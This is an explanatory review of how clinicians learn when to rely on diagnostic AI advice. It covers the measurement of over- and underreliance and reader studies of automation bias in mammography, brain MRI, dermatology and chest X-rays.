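# Onboarding clinicians to diagnostic AI: teaching doctors when to use an AI tool's advice and when to set it aside

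## What onboarding to a diagnostic AI is and how reliance is measured

Onboarding to a diagnostic AI is the training a clinician gets before she starts using a particular tool. It is meant to teach her in which cases the tool's advice helps and in which it misleads. For example, a radiologist's first impression of a chest X-ray may be that the lung is normal, while a program that analysed the same image reports "pneumonia". The program is usually right, but she cannot tell from the screen whether it is right this time.

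To decide whether to believe it, she would need to know how often the tool reports pneumonia in healthy lungs, and whether that happens more on some images, perhaps bedside X-rays or images of lungs with old scars. She would also need to know how well radiologists do on those same images, because a tool that errs on one bedside X-ray in five is still worth using if she errs on one in three. Finally, she would need to know whether the tool had any information besides the image, such as the patient's temperature.

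Clinicians often have to work out for themselves when to rely on a diagnostic AI. In the MIT News article *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant*, Hussein Mozannar, then a graduate student at MIT, says that people often get AI tools with no training in when they help, although almost every other tool comes with a tutorial. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares onboarding to the class people might take before they operate a machine. Mozannar and colleagues tested their training method on traffic lights in blurry images and on multiple-choice questions, not on diagnosis. Radiologists in the interview study *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* described learning on the job instead. "As we use it more, we learn where it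 often gets things wrong," one of them said of chest X-ray AI, adding that she rechecks those findings more carefully. This works, but it means clinicians learn from errors on real patients.

Onboarding overlaps with two other kinds of teaching. General AI education covers what a neural network is, how developers train one, and why it may fail on patients unlike those in its training data. This knowledge applies to any tool, so it doesn't cover the errors specific to one. Software instruction covers the controls, such as how to open the result or hide the coloured overlay. A radiologist could master both and still not know whether to trust the tool when it reports pneumonia on a bedside X-ray. Training packages tend to combine all three, but only the part about when to use the advice is onboarding in the strict sense.

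### What pathologists asked for

In medicine, the idea goes back to a study at Google. In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, to learn what information they need when first introduced to a diagnostic assistant. The interviews took place before, during and after the pathologists saw a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted much more than an explanation of why the model had graded a particular slide as it did. Before starting, they wanted to know about the model as a whole: its known strengths and limitations, its point of view, and its design objective.

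A model's "point of view" is the set of grading habits it learns from the people who graded its training data. Grading prostate cancer takes judgement, and pathologists often disagree about the same tissue, so the participating pathologists wanted to know who had supplied the grades and whether the model leaned towards severe or mild ones. The design objective is what the developers optimised the model for. They may have tuned it to miss as few tumours as possible, even if that meant more false alarms, or accepted more missed tumours to reduce false alarms. They may also have built it to work alone or to compensate for mistakes that doctors commonly make. Participants compared all this to what they know about a colleague when they ask for a second opinion, which lets them allow for a colleague's tendency to grade severely.

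Interviews like these show what experts want, which may differ from what makes them more accurate. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how the same group encountered this difference when writing real training materials. Pathologists had asked for the model's strengths and weaknesses, so the team gave them standard performance figures, which the pathologists did not know how to use. Part of the problem was that they had no comparable figures for themselves, and doctors who don't know their own weaknesses can't tell where the model would help them.

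The team then compared the model with general pathologists, grade by grade, and found that the model was particularly good at telling grade group 1 (the mildest) from grade group 2 and could keep pathologists from grading too high there. The final slide deck advised pathologists who were unsure between the two groups to consider the AI's suggestion carefully if it suggested group 1. This is a reliance rule, an instruction to use or ignore the AI on a described group of cases. Of the 17 pathologists who gave feedback after using the tool, many called this rule the most valuable part of the deck.

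The team could not meet some requests at first. When pathologists asked how the model behaved on difficult material, such as crushed tissue, the team had to relabel cases to find out, because the labels in the data recorded the cancer grade but not the state of the tissue. Years later, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah interviewed 12 health professionals and four students of medicine and health for *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI* (2024), and wrote that the field still lacked an understanding of how to present an AI to users without a technical background.

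### Readers, reference standards and ways of working

To find out whether clinicians use a tool well, researchers mostly run reader studies, in which clinicians, called readers, interpret a fixed set of images, usually with and without AI. The researchers score the answers against a reference standard, the diagnosis they treat as correct. This standard may be a firm fact, such as a later biopsy result, or expert opinion. In the Google work on prostate cancer, it came from pathologists who specialise in urology, so an "error" there means a disagreement with specialists. One reader in that work said that without knowing how well the model agreed with specialists, they might have been more inclined to ignore it and go with their own first impression.

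Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or tool calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases it calls negative. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a study of 220 women, reports a sensitivity of 85.2% and a specificity of 79.5% for a commercial AI, against 84.3% and 84.5% for radiologists. Because cancer is rare in screening (the study uses a rate of 0.6%), even this small gap in specificity produces many more false alarms. In 1,000 examinations, six of them with cancer, the AI and the radiologists would each flag about five of the six cancers, but the AI would also flag about 204 healthy examinations and the radiologists about 154. A clinician who knew only that the tool is "81% accurate" could not tell that its extra errors, compared with the radiologists, are nearly all false alarms.

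The AI's output can reach the reader in several ways. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, describes the arrangements in use for chest images:

- With the AI as a *concurrent reader*, the radiologist sees its results while she interprets the images.
- With the AI as a *second reader*, she reads the scan unaided, then switches the AI on and can revise her answer. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*, many approved products work this way.
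- With the AI as a *first reader*, she would check only what the AI has picked out. No regulator had licensed this for clinical work when the European guide appeared.

In breast screening, an AI can also serve as a separate reader. Many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram and an arbitrator settle disagreements. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* examined what would happen if an AI replaced one of the two radiologists. In that arrangement, the arbitrator may be the person who most needs to know the AI's weaknesses. The term "second reader" also has a different meaning in breast screening, where it refers to whoever reads the mammogram second, human or machine. In chest imaging, it means an AI that the radiologist consults after her own reading.

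The timing of the AI's advice can change how readers behave and determines what a study can measure. A study that shows the case and the advice together has no record of what the radiologist thought without the AI, which it would have if she had committed to an answer first.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means using the AI's advice where it improves the answer and setting it aside where it does not. Researchers have not settled on how to measure it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives one common definition: the person agrees with the AI when it is correct and disagrees when it is wrong. The weakness of this definition is that it counts agreement as reliance even when the person would have given the same answer without the AI, as when a radiologist and an AI both identify an obvious pneumonia.

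Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a way round this. The person answers alone, then sees the advice, then answers again. The researchers drop all cases where the first answer and the advice were the same, since an unchanged answer there reveals nothing about whom the person relied on. Two kinds of case remain, and each gets its own measure:

- *Relative AI reliance* = cases where the reader was wrong, the AI was right and the reader switched ÷ all cases where the reader was wrong and the AI was right.
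- *Relative self-reliance* = cases where the reader was right, the AI was wrong and the reader held firm ÷ all cases where the reader was right and the AI was wrong.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1. A low score on relative AI reliance means underreliance, where the reader often rejects correct advice when her own judgement is wrong. A low score on relative self-reliance means overreliance, where she often abandons a correct answer to follow wrong advice.

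An invented reader study with 200 cases shows the arithmetic.

| Reader's first answer | AI advice | Cases | After seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 140 | 140 right |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches on 18; 12 stay wrong |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Holds firm on 13; 7 become wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 wrong |

Relative AI reliance is 18/30, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 13/20, or 65%. The reader alone gets 160 cases right (80%), the AI alone 170 (85%), and the two together 140 + 18 + 13 = 171 (85.5%). Always picking the better of the two answers would get 190 right (95%). The 19-case difference comes from 12 cases where the reader kept a wrong answer despite good advice and 7 where she gave up a right one.

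How much of that gap training can close depends on the kind of mistakes the AI makes. Schemmer and colleagues draw on a distinction between systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person can learn, such as false alarms on scarred lungs, and random errors, which follow no pattern. If all of an AI's errors were random, the most accurate policy would be to always follow an AI that is more accurate than the reader on average and never follow one that is less accurate. Training readers in when to believe it would not help. So the 190 is an upper limit that no real reader should expect to reach.

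The two measures also give a condition for the pair to beat the AI working alone. The wrong advice the reader resists has to outnumber the right advice she refuses:

relative self-reliance × (reader right, AI wrong) > (1 − relative AI reliance) × (reader wrong, AI right)

In the example, 13 > 12, so the pair beats the AI by one case. Schemmer and colleagues offer this as the test for beating both the AI and the human, but strictly it only shows that the pair beats the AI. To beat the unaided reader as well, the pair needs more helpful switches than harmful ones, and the example has 18 helpful and 7 harmful. When the unaided reader is better than the AI, the pair can pass Schemmer and colleagues' test even though the advice makes her less accurate.

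### What overall accuracy leaves out

The 85.5% figure gives very little information about this reader, because others could give the same first answers on the same 200 cases and reach the same total in quite different ways.

| Reader | Switches to right advice | Holds firm against wrong advice | Answers changed | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader above | 18 of 30 | 13 of 20 | 25 | 171 |
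| Follows almost always | 30 of 30 | 1 of 20 | 49 | 171 |
| Seldom changes her mind | 11 of 30 | 20 of 20 | 11 | 171 |
| Changes her mind on the wrong cases | 5 of 30 | 0 of 20 | 25 | 145 |

The reader who follows almost always needs to learn where the AI fails. The one who seldom changes her mind needs to learn where it is better than she is. Give either of them the other's training and she may get worse, and a trainer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to treat them differently. Counting changed answers doesn't solve the problem either. The reader who changes her mind on the wrong cases revises exactly as many answers as the original reader, 25, and ends up with 26 fewer right. (Percentages from 20 or 30 cases are also rough, a problem for anyone who wants to test an individual clinician.)

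Studies still rely heavily on such figures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched their answers. Ten used the two measures from Schemmer and colleagues. Another ten used an older approach that ignores the person's first answer. It counts any final answer that follows wrong advice as overreliance and any that rejects correct advice as underreliance.

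The choice of measure matters a good deal for anyone comparing results. In the 200-case example, the AI is wrong 30 times, and the reader ends up with a wrong answer in 17 of those cases. She gives up a correct answer in seven and was already wrong in the other ten. For the same behaviour, the older approach gives 57% overreliance (17 of 30), while the newer one, which counts only cases where she first disagreed with the AI, gives 35% (7 of 20). Underreliance is 7% on the older approach (12 refusals out of 170 correct suggestions) and 40% on the newer one (12 of the 30 she first disagreed with). The newer measures are the better guide to how a reader handles disagreement, but they leave out the ten cases in which wrong advice confirmed a wrong first answer, which are as bad for the patient as any other error.

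Asking readers for a first answer can also change the behaviour being measured. A reader who has already committed to an answer may cling to it, or may have thought harder than she would have if she had seen the AI's result from the start. Schemmer and colleagues therefore call their measurement an approximation of real behaviour. The approximation should be closest in clinics that also show the AI's result after a first reading.

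In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or novices. One exception in the wider literature is *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), in which 223 dermatologists each judged 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with advice. The researchers deliberately made the advice wrong for five of the lesions. Researchers use these planted errors to test whether participants resist wrong advice.

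The dermatologists switched to right advice in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%) and held firm against wrong advice in 487 of 569 (86%). Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, from 64% to 65%. The advice itself was right 79% of the time, and always choosing the better answer would have given 90%. The advice corrected 139 answers and made 82 correct ones wrong, and the dermatologists did not use the great majority of the good advice. The small change in accuracy does not show this. The scoring probably somewhat exaggerates how much good advice they ignored. Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted anything near the middle as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from "probably benign" to "can't tell" on a melanoma had taken some of the advice but was not counted as switching. The advice was also simulated, and no patient was at stake.

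### Trust and reliance

Reliance is a behavior and trust is an attitude, so a clinician can have one without the other. A radiologist may distrust a program and still follow it on a case she is unsure about, or trust it in general and overrule it on a particular X-ray. Many studies nevertheless ask clinicians how much they trust the tool, which is much easier than measuring reliance.

An experiment that Schemmer and colleagues ran with their own measures shows that people's reliance on an AI can change while their stated trust stays nearly the same. They recruited 200 lay people online to sort hotel reviews into real and fake, with advice from an AI. For half of the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it. Those participants switched to correct advice more often, in 39% of cases against 30%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Their stated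 trust was practically the same as that of the others, 4.4 against 4.45 on a seven-point scale, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the change.

Among the dermatologists, stated trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards the advice. Küper and colleagues also report shares of 24.1% and 21% for the two reliance measures, but the test statistics printed beside them correspond to about 6% and 4%. The higher figures appear to be correlations reported as shares of variance.

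The link between trust and reliance was weak but similar in both experiments. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to take its correct advice when they had been wrong, and less likely to resist its wrong advice when they had been right. This evidence suggests that training that only made clinicians more trusting would reduce underreliance but increase overreliance. Whether patients benefited would depend on how often each kind of disagreement came up.

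## How often clinicians follow wrong AI advice

Ten experienced mammogram readers working alone found most of the cancers that an AI had missed, but they found fewer than half of those cancers when working with the AI. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms unaided, then interpreted the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial program from Lunit, which outlines suspicious areas and scores each one from 0 to 100. The program displayed every area that scored 10 or more. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes.

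The researchers chose cases on which the AI was often wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 mammograms (false negatives) and marked something harmless in 14 healthy ones (false positives). It was right about the other 32, of which 26 showed cancer. The reference standard was pathology results or three years of follow-up.

On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from 10 cancers found to five or six. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the full paper in *Radiology*, gives a p-value of 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the fall is much less certain. The abstract gives no confidence intervals, and with only 14 cases, each cancer changes a reader's sensitivity by seven percentage points.

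The AI's false positives did not cause this harm. On the 14 healthy mammograms that the AI wrongly marked, readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the AI's help. These cases were already hard, since the typical reader working alone raised a false alarm on 11 of the 14. On one normal mammogram reproduced by AuntMinnie, the AI marked three areas. Six of the ten readers wrongly picked out an area when they read it alone, but only two did so with the AI's marks.

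So the readers were not just following the AI's suggestions. They may have dismissed weak marks but assumed unmarked tissue was safe, and so dropped their own suspicions wherever the AI had marked nothing. They would then miss cancers that the AI had missed, but also raise fewer false alarms. They may also have become more reluctant to call anything suspicious by the second round. The study cannot rule this out, because every reader did the unaided round first and nobody read the cases twice without AI.

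The readers were experts in mammography but had limited exposure to AI tools. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, lists this as a limitation of the study, along with the single vendor and the small number of healthy mammograms that the AI had correctly left unmarked. The readers' limited exposure makes the result more relevant to onboarding, because clinicians about to start using a new tool are in much the same position.

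### The 2023 experiment with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, in radiologists with different amounts of experience. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes *Radiology*, the first ten suggestions were all correct and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

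Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

| Radiologists | Number | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-point drop probably overstates the harm from wrong advice. Both columns show results with advice on the screen, so the 79.7% is not what the inexperienced group would have scored alone. If they would have scored 65% unaided (an invented figure), about 15 points of the gap would be help from right advice and about 45 would be harm from wrong advice. Taib and colleagues' design is better in this respect because it includes an unaided reading of the same cases.

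The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have made the later errors more convincing. The supposed AI was right on 70% of the next 40 cases. A tool with that accuracy would get ten cases in a row right only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028), so a radiologist who noticed the run had good reason to think the tool was much more accurate than it was. If she had started by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after ten correct suggestions she would have estimated a 92% chance (11/12) that the next one would be right.

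Some of what looks like automation bias in this experiment may therefore have been a sensible conclusion from a misleading sample. We can't tell how much, because all the radiologists began with the same run. An onboarding session that demonstrates a tool only on cases it gets right could leave clinicians more willing to follow its mistakes.

### False alarms on brain scans

Wrong marks did mislead inexperienced readers in another study, which used brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst, on 20 MR scans. The AI was a commercial program and its errors were real. On half the scans, it had marked at least one normal feature, such as a loop in a vessel, as an aneurysm. Each radiologist read every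 scan once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. In each session, they had the AI for one set of scans and not for the other, so the order of reading is less of a problem than in the mammography study.

The radiologists rated each stretch of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). The three residents rated the ten false marks "certainly no aneurysm" 19 times out of 30 when they worked alone, but only 7 times with the AI. The count fell from 18 to 14 for the three general radiologists, which could be chance, and stayed at 19 for the three neuroradiology specialists. The residents also recommended a follow-up MRI for these harmless findings 21 times with the AI, compared with 9 times alone. An unnecessary MRI costs money and frightens the patient, though it is far less serious than a missed cancer.

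The AI helped the same residents a great deal with the real aneurysms, raising their sensitivity from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though with so few scans that drop could also be chance. Teaching them to distrust the AI in general could easily have done more harm than good. They needed to recognise the vessel loops and similar features that the program tends to mistake for aneurysms.

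Before the first session, Kim and colleagues also showed the readers five cases in which the AI's findings were correct, partly to build trust in it, and told them to look at its marks before the original images. The study did not test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm. Many of the readers assumed that the developers had tuned it to catch nearly everything, and showed little concern about what it might miss. That assumption is dangerous if Taib and colleagues' result also holds for brain scans.

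### Changes in residents' confidence

Counting only changed answers may miss part of the AI's influence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten radiology residents rate 223 breasts, first alone and then, four weeks later, with a commercial AI's output. The residents had 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging. They changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings and their stated confidence in 19.2%. At least one of the two changed in 24.3% of readings, so only the confidence changed in 14.6%.

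Most of those changes would not affect an accuracy score, but they could matter later. For example, a resident who becomes more confident in a wrong answer because the AI agrees with it may be less likely to ask a senior colleague. Confidence rose more often than it fell, but this doesn't show that the residents became overconfident, since some of them will have been right to feel more confident.

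The 9.7% is not a rate of following wrong advice either. It includes changes for the better, and on the whole the residents moved closer to the experts. Of the breasts that two expert radiologists placed in BI-RADS category 4 or 5, the suspicious end of the scale, the residents initially placed 72.0% there and later 82.3%. (The experts' opinion was the reference standard, so these figures say nothing directly about cancers found.)

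The changes also can't all be attributed to the AI. The study had no control arm in which residents read the images a second time without it, and people often change their minds on a second look. Four more weeks of training could also have changed some answers. But the researchers showed the residents their first answers during the second session, which probably made them more likely to keep those answers.

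### Why readers follow wrong advice

"Automation bias" describes a behaviour that may have any of three explanations. The reader may search the image less carefully because she expects the AI to find any abnormalities. She may search properly but let the AI's suggestion influence how she interprets what she sees, which is known as anchoring. Or she may reach the right answer on her own, notice that the AI disagrees and conclude that she is probably wrong. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. For example, a reader who searches too little needs a habit of searching the whole image, while one who doubts herself needs to know which cases she reads better than the AI.

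The eye-tracking data offer some support for reduced search. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, compared with 0.47 without the AI. Taib and colleagues, whom Hall quotes, read this as "reduced search effort". But over a 25-second reading, the difference is about 11 fixations instead of 12, and one fewer fixation seems unlikely to explain the loss of four or five cancers out of 14. The figure also covers the whole mammogram, so it can't show whether readers never looked at the cancer or looked at it and dismissed it. Telling these apart would require knowing how long their eyes rested on the cancer itself.

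The readers also made slightly shorter fixations in one group of cases, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Taib and colleagues report this change for the false positives in their abstract, but AuntMinnie reports it for the missed cancers. If the abstract is right, the readers made shorter fixations on images with false marks and still judged them better.

Looking at less of the image isn't always harmful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists reading mammograms with AI spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved. This focus presumably helps when the AI has marked the right place and hurts when it hasn't. AI also doesn't always narrow the search. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, found that boxes around suspicious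 areas led radiologists to read for longer and cover more of the lungs.

Anchoring is harder to isolate because it leaves no obvious trace in eye movements. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study that scored anchoring and automation bias separately on cases the researchers had manipulated. The least experienced radiologists had rates of 38.3% for anchoring and 41.7% for automation bias, and the most experienced had rates of 28.3% and 30.0%. The two rates are so close in both groups that the scores may largely measure the same behaviour.

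Making readers answer before they see the advice is the best way to separate self-doubt from the other two explanations. Neither reduced search nor anchoring on the AI can affect that first answer. Dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study still gave up 14% of their correct first answers when the advice was wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, also compared answers before and after AI feedback. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points across all participants and by 9.6 points among students.

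Self-doubt can therefore cause overreliance without search or anchoring, since these people had the right answer and gave it up. The losses are well below those in the mammography experiments, where the advice was on the screen during the reading. Search and anchoring might explain the difference, but so might the different tasks, readers and tools. A fair test would give comparable readers the same wrong advice on the same cases, showing it to some before their first answer and to others afterward.

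Some clinicians may follow the AI without believing it. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of possible legal consequences. Knowing the tool's weaknesses better would not change that.

It is also doubtful that people defer to machines more than to other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader was more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from an AI than one from a radiologist, with roughly twice the odds of a correct final decision. Following bad advice may be mostly an ordinary problem of taking advice under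 uncertainty, in which case clinicians already have some practice with it from working with colleagues.

### How far the numbers carry over to practice

None of these experiments can show how often clinicians follow wrong advice at work. Sánchez points out that Dratsch and colleagues' study shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but does not estimate the effect in routine screening. One reason is that the AI was simulated. Planted errors may be quite unlike a real program's mistakes, which tend to occur on images that people also find difficult. Taib and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting cases that real programs had got wrong, as did Kim and colleagues.

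All three studies included far more AI errors than a clinician would normally see, but they exaggerated missed disease much more than false alarms. In 1,000 screening examinations, the commercial breast AI from the earlier example would miss about one cancer and raise about 204 false alarms. In the eye-tracking study, the AI missed a cancer in 14 of 60 examinations, more than 200 times as often. It raised false alarms in another 14, which is close to the commercial tool's rate.

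For aneurysms, false alarms made up a smaller share of the marked scans in the experiment than they would in practice. Half of the marked scans in Kim and colleagues' test set showed a real aneurysm. Kim and colleagues also give an example in which 2% of patients have an aneurysm and the AI has 91.2% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity. About 16% of all scans would then be false alarms and fewer than 2% would be true ones, so only about one marked scan in ten would show a real aneurysm. (They give 11.3%, but that is the ratio of true alarms to false ones. The share of alarms that are true is 10.1%.) A radiologist who used such a tool every day would see about nine false alarms for every true one and might soon learn to dismiss its marks, including some that are correct.

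Clinicians may find it harder to catch an AI's mistakes when it misses disease, because these mistakes are rare. With the breast AI in the example, a radiologist would see about 890 healthy examinations with no alarm for every one with a cancer the AI missed. She would be right almost every time if she treated "no alarm" as "no cancer", so she would have little chance to learn where this fails. People are also worse at finding things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites research in which computer aids reduced this effect when they were accurate but increased the number of missed cancers when they were not.

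Hall quotes Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, who warned in an editorial on the eye-tracking study that radiologists used to a well-performing AI may not notice when an update to the software or the mammography machine makes the AI worse. She recommended that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients. So the experiments may underestimate how likely a reader is to go along with an AI that misses a cancer, though they greatly exaggerate how often such misses happen.

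Readers also behave differently in studies than in clinical practice. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared radiologists' decisions in a test with many cancers to the original decisions on the same kind of mammograms in routine screening. Even without AI, the radiologists in the test had much higher sensitivity and much lower specificity, probably because they expected to find cancer. With AI support, their sensitivity fell by 7% and their specificity rose by 28%, the same directions as in the two groups of AI errors that Taib and colleagues examined. Kim and colleagues suspect that their readers were more thorough than usual because the readers knew they were looking for aneurysms.

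The best evidence from real screening suggests that AI support doesn't worsen overall results, but it doesn't measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers found between screening rounds, which include those the readers missed, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without).

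A gain of that size could still hide a good deal of overreliance. Suppose an AI misses 15% of cancers, and its users' detection rate for those cancers is 32 percentage points lower than it would be without the AI, as in the eye-tracking study. Overall sensitivity would drop by about five points (0.15 × 32), though a larger gain on the cancers the AI marks would outweigh that loss. At a cancer rate of 0.6%, the five-point drop would mean roughly one extra missed cancer for every 3,500 women screened. The calculation is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether the 32 points apply outside the test, but it shows that a programme can benefit from AI while some women are worse off because of it.

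Few studies have directly counted how often clinicians accept wrong advice in real care. One of the clearest counts comes from automated readings of electrocardiograms. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of incorrect automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. The errors put these patients at real risk, which no reader study can show. But there is no record of what the clinicians would have concluded from the tracing alone, so they might have made some of these mistakes anyway.

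## How often clinicians disregard correct AI advice

If a radiologist overlooks a brain bleed and dismisses the program that marked it, the patient may go untreated. Disregarding correct advice is called underreliance, and it may be common. When dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment had a wrong answer and received correct advice, they kept their answer nine times out of ten, at least by that study's strict scoring. The most detailed evidence on how underreliance happens comes from chest X-rays.

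Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI, an academic program called CheXpert, used only the image and gave a probability for each abnormality. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, who saw the X-ray and the history.

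Most participants read each patient once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart, and 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. In these two groups, the researchers could compare each radiologist's answers on the same patient with and without advice.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not significantly improve their average accuracy and slowed them down by 4%. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, brought their answers 4% closer to the reference standard. The radiologists did take the AI's predictions into account, moving their own probability estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability, but reduced it when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range.

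These radiologists also received more training on the tool than many clinicians get. They were given written and video instructions, figures comparing the AI with radiologists, and 50 example X-rays with the AI's output, and had to pass a comprehension test. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. Every participant had this training, so the experiment can't show how much it helped, but they still didn't use the advice well after receiving it.

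### Two opinions about the same shadow

Agarwal and colleagues trace the poor results to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had already seen in the X-ray.

Numbers make the second error easier to see. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. The AI then gives a high score, one that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. If the score were independent evidence, she should multiply her odds by four, to 12 to 7, or 63%. But if the AI gives that score whenever it finds this kind of shadow, she learns only that the shadow is there, which she already knew, so her estimate should stay at 30%.

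Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights that radiologists gave to the AI and to their own reading:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + 0.88 × log(odds from her own reading)

The "strength" is how much the AI's output should multiply the odds. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would give both terms a weight of 1 and count only what the AI adds to her own reading. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists used the strength the AI's output would have on its own, without discounting for overlap with their own reading. At a weight of 0.26, a score that should multiply the odds by 4 multiplies them by only about 1.4.

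The two errors can therefore have opposite effects. Three invented patients illustrate this, with the weight on the radiologist's own reading set to 1 for simplicity.

| Patient | Her first estimate | AI's evidence taken alone | What it adds to her reading | Correct estimate | Her estimate after the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a high score because of the shadow she saw | 30% | × 4 | × 1 | 30% | 38% |
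| AI detects an abnormality she missed | 10% | × 20 | × 20 | 69% | 19% |
| AI gives only a middling score to the shadow she saw | 30% | × 2 | × 0.5 | 18% | 34% |

Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the participants' recommendations that the median radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed abnormality. A radiologist with that view should recommend follow-up when the probability of an abnormality is above one in three. The first patient rises above that threshold because the radiologist counts the same evidence twice. If he is healthy, she has abandoned a correct decision, which is overreliance. She keeps the second patient below the threshold even though the AI has found something new, which is underreliance if that patient has the disease. She raises her estimate for the third patient because a middling score is slightly worrying on its own, but she should have lowered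 it, since the AI usually scores this kind of shadow higher when there is disease.

Similarly, radiologists in the experiment raised their estimates on average when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a reader who ignored the overlap would move in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, the AI increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, where ignoring the overlap would not make the reader overreact, the AI reduced the error by 0.095. In the rest, it increased the error by 0.032. Weighted by how often they occurred, these changes almost cancel out, which explains how an accurate AI could leave average accuracy unchanged.

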